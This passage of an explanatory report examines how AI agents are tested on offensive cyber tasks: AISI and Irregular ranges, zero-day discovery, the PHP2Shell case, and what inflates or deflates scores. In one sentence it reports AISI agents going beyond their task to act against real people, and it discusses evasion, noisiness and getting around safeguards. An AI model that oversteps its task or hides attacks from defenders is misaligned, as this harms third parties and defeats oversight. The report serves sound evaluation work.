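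The five hours in Constantin's headline refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. A typical run took about three times as long. People had spent five months building the network, not attacking it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some coverage compared the five hours with those five months. AISI did not report how long human attackers would have taken.

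AISI noted that GPT-5.6 Sol, which never completed the task, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Still, the difference between no successes and 23 out of 23 for the two newer models is far too large to be due to chance.

According to Zorz's account of AISI's technical report, the Astra models succeeded by forming hypotheses about the services they faced, designing experiments to test them and combining what they learned from different systems. When they lacked a working tool, they built or repaired one. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges, which may be partly because those ranges didn't require it, since a planted route can usually be exploited with known techniques. Zero Energy was the first of AISI's published tests in which a model had to do research to get through, so a comparison with older models on older ranges can't show when the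 ability first appeared.

AISI had intended the range to remain difficult for some time, but its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models "blew through" its toughest evaluations the first time AISI tested them. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't quantify the difference. The newest models succeed every time, so AISI already needs a harder test to measure further progress by success rate.

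### The head start and the missing defenders

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled and used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, so the results do not describe the public version. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI launched the model with tighter safeguards and keeps a more permissive version for approved security users.

A mistake in the range's setup matters more for judging the agents' capability. AISI meant the agents to break in from outside, through the company's exposed machines, but a network misconfiguration let them reach protected internal services from the start. They had no login details, but AISI says they were effectively in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold.

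Real networks contain mistakes like this too, and an attacker who found one would use it, so the results are still relevant to real companies. But they don't show that the models would have got past the outer defences as AISI designed them. In the next version of the range, AISI plans to run separate tests, one starting outside the network and one starting with a foothold inside it.

Zorz reports that AISI turned off a group of Windows security features that did not work well with its virtual machine setup. The network's systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A company with those features switched on and every update installed would have been a harder target, though AISI's results don't show by how much.

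The range's machines had automatic protection, but there was no security team or other AI system to investigate an alert, block an account or disconnect a machine. A 15-hour run would give a real team time to respond, but the test can't show whether the agent's behaviour would have raised an alarm. GPT-6 Astra did far worse on evasion than on the rest of Irregular's short tasks, which gives some reason to think that stealth is a weak point.

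Zero Energy also differs from most companies' networks in that it is small and has no cloud services, real users or leftovers from decades of earlier systems. An attacker would have more to search through in a real company, but also more chances to find an old account or a careless employee. AISI noted that most organisations now depend on cloud services for tasks such as checking logins. An agent that can take over a network of this kind may or may not succeed where a cloud provider handles the logins.

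Other conditions held the models back. They had no internet access, so they couldn't look anything up or reach machines outside the test. A better harness, a larger budget or directions from a human expert might have improved their results. AISI therefore calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling." That fairly describes the models' underlying ability, but they could do worse against a real company, where someone might be watching.

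AISI considers that its findings support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models, particularly the condition about devising and carrying out new attacks from start to finish against hardened targets. The evidence is strong that the attacks were new and that the models worked independently, since AISI planted no route and supplied only a goal. It is weaker on whether the models completed the attacks from start to finish, because of the accidental head start, and on whether the targets were hardened, because some protections were turned off. The range adds evidence from a whole network to OpenAI's earlier evidence from individual pieces of software.

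### An open-weight model on better-defended networks

A week after the Zero Energy results, AISI published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares a model that anybody can download with a closed one on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November. AISI chose Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which dates from June, to represent the best closed models of that time, although Anthropic has since produced more capable ones.

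One of the new ranges, Doing Life, simulates a small corporate network that follows baseline security guidance. Every machine runs real-time antivirus software, and AISI disabled the weaker login methods (Faisal, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, 2026). The machines also have security updates installed and sign the traffic they exchange. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten (AIAIAI.FYI, *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). With so few attempts, a difference of one success is too small to show which model is better. Neither model completed Zero Energy.

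AISI gave both models the same harness and tools. It tested Mythos 5 with safeguards disabled and Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot AI offers it to customers. Kimi refused none of the tasks, so an attacker would not need to remove its safeguards to use it for this kind of work.

Faisal reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42 per successful run. If that figure leaves out the cost of failed runs, an attacker should expect to pay more. At three successes in ten runs, and assuming failures cost about as much as successes, each complete attack would cost around $140 on average, which is still very little compared with hiring a skilled person for a day.

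In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, but cautioned that this did not predict whether they would match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro has now matched a model in the same line as Mythos Preview, four months after that model's release, or five months if measured by when Kimi's weights were published. AISI concludes that the gap has stayed about the same while the capability available to everyone has risen.

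If the same lag applied to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, an open-weight model would match it between January and April 2027. This is a simple extrapolation from a handful of models, and it could easily be wrong. But the timing matters more given the Zero Energy results, which show what such a model might be able to do against a network with better defences than Doing Life.

### Ranges built by others

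AISI has few ranges, and outside researchers can't readily run their own agents on them. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) describes an open benchmark intended to fill this gap. Its developers argue that earlier tests of what agents do after breaking in used small networks or fixed attack paths. They describe The Last Ones as a measurement study, not an open benchmark.

*AgentCyberRange* tests two parts of an attack. In its web exploitation track, agents attack web applications, like the one that let the intruder into the wholesaler's network. This track covers the break-in, which The Last Ones leaves out. In the post-exploitation track, agents start with a foothold in a company-like network and try to extend their control to other machines. Success in this second track does not show that an agent could have gained the foothold by itself.

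The developers also built CAGE, a system that sets up the networks, runs agents on them and checks the results automatically. Adapters let it run agents with different command-line harnesses through a common interface. This makes it easier to compare complete agents, including their harnesses, and to repeat a test often enough to get a reliable success rate. But because the benchmark is open, models could memorise it, just as they could the public exploit tests.

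Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests whole attack scenarios, unlike the firm's Atomic Challenges. Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra solved one scenario that no OpenAI model had solved before. Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol was smaller on the Atomic Challenges than on CyScenarioBench. This pattern is expected, since a small gain in reliability on single steps can decide whether an agent finishes a long attack. However, one newly solved scenario is too little evidence to confirm this explanation, and Astra may instead have acquired a particular skill that Sol lacked.

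## How are models tested on software that many organisations run?

Evaluators also have agents attack current products that many organisations use. This is closer to what real attackers do than attacking a cyber range is, but the results are harder to score and check.

As with Zero Energy, there is no known answer, so the evaluator sets a security objective, such as reading a protected file, and accepts any route to it. Before disclosing a flaw the model has exploited to the software's maintainers, someone has to confirm that the flaw exists outside the test setup, judge how serious it is and check whether anyone has already reported it.

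### Confirming what a model reports

The maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, receive many reports of possible flaws. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, wrote that between 1 July and mid-October the team published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 reports that didn't describe a vulnerability, repeated a report already in the queue or couldn't be reproduced. Some of these closed reports came from automated tools that ran PHP in ways no live website does.

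That is about seven closed reports for every published vulnerability, which shows that the number of reports can far exceed the number of vulnerabilities. The ratio isn't an error rate for AI models, because people wrote some of the reports and a duplicate may describe a real flaw. Daubois adds that ruling out a crash that doesn't reproduce takes as long as confirming a real flaw.

The PHP team also uses Daybreak Red, an OpenAI service available only to approved defenders, to help check whether a reported flaw has the claimed effect and group reports that share a cause. A person still tries to reproduce each flaw and decides how severe it is. According to Daubois, severity depends on the flaw's impact, meaning what an attacker could control and gain, but reporters neglect this more often than anything else.

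Other projects no longer openly invite people to report flaws for a reward. CERT-EU, the cyber security service of the EU institutions, reports in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery* that cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped rewarding people for reporting flaws in January 2026. In April the reward platform HackerOne suspended new submissions to its programme for open-source software because AI-generated reports had overwhelmed the people who check them. CERT-EU points out that attackers don't have to check such reports.

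### How FrontierCyber makes real systems comparable

An evaluator could have a model search popular programs for flaws and count what it finds. Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, the firm's account of its test suite, argues that such finds are strong evidence of ability but a poor way to compare models, because they depend on which program the testers picked, what tools they had and how lucky they were. A flaw may also be useless to an attacker because the faulty code never runs in a normal installation or an outsider's input doesn't reach it.

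Each FrontierCyber challenge specifies the system, the objective and the starting conditions, including the agent's access, tools and budget. The systems include phones, routers, databases and hosted services, with their usual defences in place where the setup allows. The agent chooses its own route and proves success by recovering a hidden value that appears only once it has achieved the objective.

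Irregular also leaves markers in the system to detect partial progress. For example, testers may install an app with a unique name on a phone and give the agent access only through the browser, which has no legitimate way to learn what other apps are installed. If the name appears in the agent's reasoning, the agent has probably got past a barrier, even if it never reaches the objective. Experts review such cases because they can't be interpreted automatically.

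Some challenges use an old version of a program with a known vulnerability and leave the agent to work out the exploit, so solving a challenge doesn't always mean finding a zero-day.

The software also changes between tests. If maintainers publish a flaw in August, a model tested in September may have an easier task than one tested in June. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same snapshot of the suite and at the same time, so scores from different rounds aren't comparable.

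### Hard challenges that were no harder than Medium ones

Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 226 challenges, grouped by predicted difficulty:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as Sol. According to OpenAI, Irregular estimated that across all of its tests, each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming the same price per token.

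If the difficulty predictions were right, success rates should fall from each level to the next. Instead, Sol's rate rose slightly, and Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones.

Chance could explain Astra's reversal. Irregular hasn't published how many challenges it rated Medium and Hard, but with any split that fits the published totals, a nine-point gap would appear about one time in five even if the two groups were equally difficult. Still, neither model's scores are evidence that the Hard challenges were more difficult than the Medium ones.

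Irregular predicts difficulty from features such as the programming language, how closely people have examined the code, the agent's starting privileges and the protections it faces. Some of these features may affect difficulty more for people than for models. For example, a huge, unfamiliar codebase can tire a human researcher, while an agent can read it quickly. This is a guess, and testing it would require results for each challenge.

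Irregular expects some predictions to be wrong, so it revises them after seeing how the models did and draws conclusions from the whole suite. But it defines a model's capability as the highest difficulty level the model can reach. On these figures, a model that reaches Hard has not shown much more capability than one that reaches Medium.

The Elite challenges, however, are probably harder than the Hard ones, unless some have no solution. There are only seven, and Astra failed them all, which would happen about 3% of the time if they were no harder than the Hard ones. Sol also failed all seven, but this is weaker evidence, because a model that solves 17% of challenges would fail seven in a row more than a quarter of the time.

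### Three findings of unequal severity

Irregular describes three of the zero-days that Astra found. The flaw in the open-source database system would let an attacker who could connect to a vulnerable server run commands on it and reach any data the database program could reach. This is severe because intruders are usually after stored data.

The second was the browser flaw that Astra exploited with the sandbox switched off. On an ordinary computer, an attacker would also need another flaw to escape the sandbox.

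The third was a flaw in an up-to-date phone that let an app with permission to read text messages also change or delete them. An attacker would first have to get an app onto the phone and persuade the owner to grant it access to messages. Each of the three shows that the model can find a new flaw in a real product, but exploiting them would do very different amounts of damage, and the number of challenges solved doesn't reflect that.

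### Mythos Preview and open-source code

Anthropic had tracked earlier models mainly with benchmarks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company had Claude Mythos Preview search for new zero-days, which the model couldn't have memorised, unlike the public flaws in ExploitBench.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* says the testing lasted roughly a month. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the model found "thousands" of high-severity vulnerabilities in operating systems, browsers and other software. One, in the OpenBSD operating system, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash machines remotely. Maintainers had not yet dealt with 99% of the findings, and Anthropic had not said how many of them had been validated by people.

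Without that number, "thousands" is best read as a count of what the model reported, and people may not have confirmed the severities. Some of the findings could be duplicates or mistakes like those the PHP team closes every week. The 99% figure isn't evidence against the findings, because maintainers need time to fix real flaws too.

The evidence is stronger where success was judged by a working exploit. CERT-EU cites Anthropic's test on vulnerabilities in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, in which Mythos Preview produced a working exploit 181 times in several hundred attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 had done so twice. The 181 are successful attempts, not separate flaws, but the difference between the models is too large to be due to chance. This supports Anthropic's claim about exploitation, but it can't validate the thousands of findings in other software.

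Anthropic shared the model with twelve launch partners under Project Glasswing. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could scan their own code and open-source projects. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The donations matter because a scan does little for a project if nobody has time to check the results.

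### OpenAI's browser and operating system

OpenAI's trials of Astra on a hardened browser and operating system had fewer targets and much closer supervision. OpenAI reports that the browser attack escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. That makes it a complete attack, unlike Irregular's browser case.

The operating system exploit gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine. To use it, an attacker would already need access to that machine, as the wholesaler's intruder had after breaking into the website. In both trials, OpenAI gave Astra the source code, which an attacker would also have for open-source software but not for most commercial products.

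After its experts checked the exploits, OpenAI had Astra write reports and propose fixes, then passed the findings to the maintainers. These successes are well validated, but they don't give a success rate. OpenAI writes that its targets included a browser and an operating system, so there may have been others on which Astra failed.

Sandbox Bench, OpenAI's test on software like its own, gives a little more detail about failures. Astra succeeded on four of five programs that run other code, five of fourteen that read files and one of three that control outgoing traffic. It failed on the other twelve programs in these groups, though the groups are small. OpenAI notes that it doesn't rely on any of this software alone, since further barriers surround it.

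### Misconfigurations in AISI's own cloud

AISI spent two weeks searching the staging version of its research platform for setup mistakes rather than software flaws. The platform runs on Amazon's cloud service, according to AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*. AISI assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data or credentials.

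The teams tried three methods. In the first, a coding agent reviewed the platform's source code. In the second, an agent explored the running system alone. In the third, a security researcher directed the model, approved each action and followed up the best leads by hand.

Reviewing the code took the least effort to start and produced the most findings labelled "high" or "critical". An experienced engineer then found that many were less serious than the model had rated them or couldn't be exploited. Some were deliberate compromises by AISI, and others were already handled by protections elsewhere in the code. Sorting these out took so much of the senior engineers' time that code review took more human hours than any other method.

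The two methods that worked on the live system both found a serious mistake in how the platform separated its users. Exploiting it took five steps in a row and gave an ordinary user access to other people's work and data. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it but thought a routine review would probably miss it. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000.

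Trying an attack on the running system is a form of validation, because a protection the model has overlooked will stop the attack. This probably explains much of the difference between the methods, although AISI tried them on only one platform.

The staging system had the same monitoring as the live one, so the study also shows a little of what a defender would notice. A basic commercial alert system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, but a more advanced one detected some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials. AISI doesn't report whether anyone could have stopped the agent in time.

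These mistakes exposed only AISI. Thousands of organisations rent the same cloud services, but each sets them up in its own way, so an attacker would have to repeat the search for each organisation. At these prices, that might not be much of an obstacle.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, showed that it can take much more than finding a flaw to cause actual harm. Either flaw let an attacker with no login run code on the server, but only under certain conditions. About 70% of websites use PHP, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026). If the wholesaler's ordering website ran on PHP, the intruder might not have needed a mistake in the website's own program.

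The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer had already come across one of the problems in 2024, while fixing another issue found by an outside audit. The team suspected that an attacker could exploit it but found no way to do so. Every possible fix risked breaking other software or creating new problems, and the team, which needed consensus, couldn't agree on one. Work stopped and restarted for months, a delay the Foundation calls "a structural failure".

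On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, reported a working attack with the same cause. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day, and the security company Wiz did so on 24 August. The fix became the Foundation's top security priority. The AI-assisted research mattered more for proving how serious the flaw was than for discovering it. Whittaker credits both the researchers and the AI they used, so the case isn't a test of a model working alone.

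The PHP project had also scanned its code with Claude Mythos earlier in the year. The Foundation says the danger became clear from the August reports, and it doesn't credit the earlier scan with revealing it. A scan that finds nothing alarming is weak evidence that a program is safe.

The fix took ten weeks, even as a top priority. Meanwhile, the Foundation worked with the largest web hosts so they could protect their servers before the public release. Two days before the target date, the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) describes how the leak turned the release into an emergency, and the PHP project published the fixes early, on 21 October.

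After a fix is published, server operators still have to install it. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell whether it had installed. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, a disruption that didn't require a successful attack.

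Attacks began before the fixes came out. Amazon recorded an attempt on 17 October, three days before the leak. Whittaker suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently. In *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, Arghire (2026) reported mass activity after the release and noted that many servers ran outdated versions of PHP.

Most of that activity had no confirmed result. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that, as of 26 October, researchers in Delft had logged more than 50,000 attempts on decoy servers and other monitored addresses, from over 600 sources in 70 countries. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity had recorded 35 successful attacks on his own decoys, which he had deliberately made easy to exploit. The two counts come from separate sets of decoys, so they can't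 be used to calculate a success rate.

There was still no publicly known successful attack on a real organisation. The security firm Palo Alto Networks had linked an intrusion at a European government agency to the flaws, but withdrew the claim when it couldn't confirm how the intruder had got in. Some victims may not have noticed an attack or may have kept quiet about it. A reliable exploit was also possible, since Trail of Bits, another security firm, described having an unreleased one that worked against standard configurations.

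Early fixes at large hosts and the difficulty of exploiting the flaws, both of which Whittaker points to, may have limited the damage. The shutdowns may have helped too. These factors coincided, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. The lack of known victims doesn't settle that question, because the reaction may have prevented successful attacks.

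The flaws could expose no more organisations than used PHP. How many of those an attacker could harm depended on how reliable the exploit was, who learned of it first and how quickly people installed the fix. A test of a model measures only the exploit's reliability.

### Secrecy and outside checking

Readers cannot check many of these results, because OpenAI and Irregular are withholding the details and most of the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview found were still unfixed when Anthropic announced them.

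This causes practical problems. In its announcement of 1 September, OpenAI wrote that Astra had combined several vulnerabilities to take over the operating system. In the system card two days later, it described a successful exploit that used one vulnerability. Perhaps Astra built more than one exploit, or one of the accounts is imprecise. Outsiders cannot tell which, and the difference matters for judging how well the model chains vulnerabilities together.

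It is also unclear whether OpenAI and Irregular describe the same database flaw. OpenAI's summary of Irregular's tests mentions a vulnerability that lets someone without a login read and change any data in a widely used cloud database. Irregular's own account describes an open-source database and an attacker who can run commands on the server.

The argument for secrecy is that it protects the people who use the software, and the PHP case supports it. Two catalogue numbers were enough to disrupt a plan that had worked for months, and large hosts had used those months to prepare. If Calif had published its attack in August so that others could check it, nobody would have had a fix to install.

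But secrecy protects users less the longer it lasts. Calif and OpenAI reported the same cause on the same day, so others with similar tools could presumably have found it, and the attempt on 17 October suggests somebody did. By then, everyone outside the group of early hosts was exposed without knowing it. A finding kept quiet with no deadline may also go unfixed, as the one in PHP did from 2024. The case for secrecy is therefore strong while maintainers work on a fix and users install it, but weak after that.

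Once the details are public, other people can test the claim, as researchers did with PHP within days of the release. They can confirm that the flaw was real and serious, but they can't repeat the original measurement because a newer model's training data may include descriptions of the flaw. To check whether the first model worked without help, they would need the evaluator to share the record of its run.

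Even before a fix is ready, an evaluator could, without helping an attacker, report how many targets it tried, how many runs failed, how many findings the maintainers confirmed and what severity they assigned. Irregular reports the number of challenges and the success rates, which let outsiders notice the problem with its difficulty ratings. OpenAI gives no comparable count of targets for its browser and operating system trials.

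## What besides the model's ability moves a score?

Even a full count of targets, failures and confirmed findings describes a model only under the conditions of one test. The same model can get a different result with a different harness, budget or starting point. Whether a result is too high or too low depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. The comparison below is with what a capable attacker could do with the same model against a real organisation.

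### Harness and tools

A poor harness keeps a model from using some of its ability. For example, it might cut off a long output that contained a password, or lack a tool that the model knows how to use. A simple harness therefore tends to make a model look weaker than it would be if an attacker used it with a better harness. AISI acknowledges that its own harness lowers success rates, but keeps it simple so that it can compare models over time.

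How much the harness affects a score is uncertain. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Wei and colleagues showing that attackers can improve an agent's capability by over 40% within a fixed computing budget, though perhaps not through the harness alone. The results of *AgentCyberRange* can't isolate the harness's effect either, because its developers ran most models in their makers' own harnesses. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex solved 31.7% of the post-exploitation tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code solved 15.0%. Some of that gap may be due to Codex, but measuring how much would require running the same model in both harnesses.

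A model without internet access can't look anything up or download a tool, so it will probably do worse than an attacker's model would. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that agents had access in an earlier cyber evaluation because attackers have it too. In a few runs, agents went beyond their task and used it to act against real people, and AISI has since tightened its controls. Internet access can also inflate a score, since Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues saw agents retrieve published solutions.

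### The token cap

A cap on tokens also lowers scores, because it ends some runs that would have succeeded. AISI has six single tasks that it estimates would take an expert eight hours or more. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. When AISI removed the cap, the model solved the sixth every time too.

AISI keeps the token cap because without it the newest models would succeed too often for AISI to estimate how long a task they can handle. But recent models gain more from extra tokens than older models do, including on the simulated networks, so a low cap hides part of the progress between generations.

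### The version of the model

A developer may train a model further after an evaluator has tested it, so a score from an early checkpoint can be too low. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) traces a public disagreement partly to this. Some people had argued that Claude Mythos Preview was no better at cyber tasks than GPT-5.5, based on results from an early internal checkpoint that was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger.

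Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index and estimated that the April version was seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, but a reader who didn't know which checkpoint each evaluator used could easily have thought that two correct results contradicted each other.

### Safeguards and refusals

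When safeguards are on, a model's score depends on how often it refuses as well as on its ability. In OpenAI's tests with requests designed to get around the safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of them and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. Astra does much better when the safeguards are off, but an evaluator who tested the public versions of both models might conclude that it was the less capable attacker.

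*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) shows that models differ widely in their willingness to help with cyber misuse. The researchers, who work at Scale AI, a company that tests models for others, used 1,849 prompts asking for such help. The leading open-weight model gave a forbidden answer to 44% of them. Every leading closed model did so less than 16% of the time, and the best two less than 1%. These rates don't measure whether the answers would have worked in an attack.

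Results with safeguards disabled overstate what an ordinary user can get from a closed model, but not what someone who gets around the safeguards could do.

Evaluators also have to decide how to count refusals. *AgentCyberRange* left out 12 trials that Claude Opus 4.7 ended for safety reasons. Counting them as failures would have lowered the model's score. Leaving them out makes sense in a test of ability, but it makes the model look more useful to an attacker than its public version is.

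### Starting position and hints

*AgentCyberRange* directly tests how hints affect scores. At the hardest level, the agent gets only the address of a website or of the first machine in a network. At the next level, it also learns which pages are vulnerable or how the network is laid out. At the easiest level, it gets the type of each vulnerability or details of the weaknesses along the route through the network. Going from the hardest level to the easiest raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 16.1% to 33.0% on websites and from 31.7% to 46.3% inside networks.

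Hints help so much because finding the right place to attack is a large part of the work. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the website vulnerabilities two interactions away from the starting page, but 11% of those six away. One agent's success rate rose by almost 22 percentage points when it was told which pages were vulnerable.

A test with hints or a foothold overstates what an outsider could do with the model alone. It may be a fair test of what a dishonest employee or someone who has bought a stolen password could do. Zero Energy's head start, which AISI gave by accident, had the same effect as a hint.

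### Missing defenders and free alarms

The ranges AISI used to test Mythos Preview did not penalize an agent for actions that would trigger a security alert. The agent could scan every machine or try one password after another, which might get an intruder thrown out of a well-monitored network. Because the ranges had no defenders, scores were higher than they would be against such a network.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues measured the effect of active defence by running an AI attacker on the same networks with and without AI defenders, which could repair machines, watch for intruders and respond. On two ranges, one with 6 machines and one with 30, the attacker captured every flag when unopposed and none against the most effective defence. In a military exercise, it took over all 16 machines without defenders and none with them. On a simulated company network, the defender slowed it by a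 factor of three and cut the number of machines it took over by 45%.

These results show that defenders can make a large difference, but the defenders had advantages that a real security team often lacks. In one setup, one agent had full control of every machine and could change them all at once. Repairing a machine in a range may also close the only route planted for the attacker, whereas a real company has other ways in. Some of the researchers work for a security firm or a company that sells cyber ranges, so they have a commercial interest in showing that ranges need AI defenders.

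A weak defender may make no difference to the attacker's score. A smaller model defending the company network detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger model had, but it left the passwords unchanged and locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

How much a defender could do also depends on how visible the agents are. In *AgentCyberRange*, agents adapted when antivirus software blocked them, but repeatedly set off decoys and left warnings in the logs. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites the NCSC's view in March 2026 that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was hardly better at evasion than its predecessor, which suggests that this weakness remained in September. Some of the noise may come from how evaluators set up their tests, though, because an agent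 has little reason to be quiet if alarms have no consequences.

### Faults in the test environment

Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same target. If an evaluator doesn't restore the machines between runs, later runs can start with a similar advantage and score too high. The software behind *AgentCyberRange* resets the target after each run to prevent this. It also records why each run ended, so a crash in the test system doesn't count as a failure by the agent.

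Other faults lower scores by making some tasks unsolvable. ExploitGym's developers told Epoch AI that only an estimated 60–70% of the software flaws it tests let an attacker run code in the default setup. If that also holds for the version OpenAI uses, GPT-6 Astra's score of 42.4% is between 61% and 71% of the highest possible score. Epoch AI also judged that about 5% of the descriptions in CyberGym were too vague to identify the flaw. A model that seems to have stopped improving on such a benchmark may have run out of solvable tasks.

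### Repeated attempts

If an agent has a chance *p* of succeeding in one run, it has a chance 1 − *p* of failing. When the runs are independent, it fails all of *k* runs with a chance of (1 − *p*)^*k*. Its chance of succeeding at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*:

| Chance per run | At least once in 3 runs | In 10 runs | In 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 56% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | 81% |
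| 30% | 66% | 97% | Over 99% |

Evaluators count attempts differently, as Epoch AI found when it collected their results. OpenAI has reported whether a model solved each of its internal ranges at least once in 16 attempts. Anthropic allowed eight attempts in a test on smart contracts, which are programs that control cryptocurrency. Results on Irregular's CyScenarioBench are for single attempts. A model that succeeds in one run out of twenty would score 5% on single attempts, but would more likely than not pass a test that allowed 16.

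The formula applies to a single target. Using it on an average over many targets is misleading, because the average mixes targets an agent nearly always breaks with those it never does. In *AgentCyberRange*, GPT-5.5 averaged 31.7% on the post-exploitation tasks. From that average, the formula gives 68% of tasks solved at least once in three runs. The actual figure was 43.9%, because some tasks were beyond the agent and retrying didn't help with those.

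In a test, every run starts on a fresh copy of the target, and nobody remembers the last attempt. An attacker developing an exploit for shared software on their own computer can also fail a hundred times without the maintainers or any user noticing. They can keep trying on a live network too if nobody reads the alerts, or move on to another organisation after each failure. If ten companies each had an independent 30% chance of being breached, the attacker would have a 97% chance of getting into at least one. Breaches aren't independent when companies use the same software and settings, though, so an attack that fails on one may fail on all.

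Retrying is much riskier when a failed attempt crashes a service, locks an account or sets off an alarm that someone investigates. Suppose the defenders permanently shut the attacker out after half of all failures. With a 30% chance per attempt, the attacker succeeds on 30% of attempts, gets shut out on 35% and can try again after the remaining 35%. If they keep trying until they succeed or are shut out, their overall chance of success is 30 ÷ (30 + 35), or about 46%. If the defenders caught only one failure in ten, it would be about 81%. Defenders who can't stop every attack can therefore still greatly reduce the attacker's chance of success by detecting failed attempts.

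### What ten or twelve runs can show

Evaluators usually run a long test only a few times, so chance can have a large effect on the result. Confidence intervals measure this uncertainty. The 95% intervals below, calculated with the standard exact method, exclude success rates so low that a result at least this good would occur less than 2.5% of the time, and rates so high that a result at least this bad would occur less than 2.5% of the time.

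| Model and range | Successful runs | True rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |
| Newer Mythos Preview on The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Earlier Mythos Preview on The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos 5 on Doing Life | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |

Twelve successes out of twelve don't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of about 74% would get the same result one time in forty. The difference between 74% and 100% hardly matters to an attacker who can retry, because at 74%, two attempts would give a 93% chance of at least one success. It matters more to a defender who hopes to catch the attacker after a failure.

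The two checkpoints of Mythos Preview are harder to tell apart. In 20 runs altogether, one succeeded six times and the other three. If their true success rates were the same, nine successes would split at least this unevenly more than a third of the time. An evaluator would need about 40 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%. Those runs would cost around $7,000 at Claude Opus 4.6's price of about $85 each. This isn't much for a government institute or an AI company, so price alone doesn't explain the small samples.

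Decisions about which runs to count matter more when there are few runs. An infrastructure fault cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's runs on Zero Energy. Excluding that run puts the lower end of the model's interval at 72%, while counting it as a failure would lower that to 62%. Excluding it is reasonable because the fault had nothing to do with the model.

More runs reduce only the uncertainty due to chance. Every run on Zero Energy used a network with the same misconfiguration, which gave the attacker a head start. A thousand more runs would have given a very precise success rate, but only for an attacker with that head start.

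### Do the tests overstate or understate the danger?

Some people think the tests overstate the danger because they lack defenders, a limitation AISI acknowledges. The experiments by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues support this view, as do the noisy behaviour in *AgentCyberRange* and Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

In later results, the two Astra models got through Zero Energy despite its automatic endpoint protection, and Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 sometimes completed Doing Life, where every machine ran antivirus software. Automatic defences alone evidently don't make a network safe from these models, though Zero Energy had no security team.

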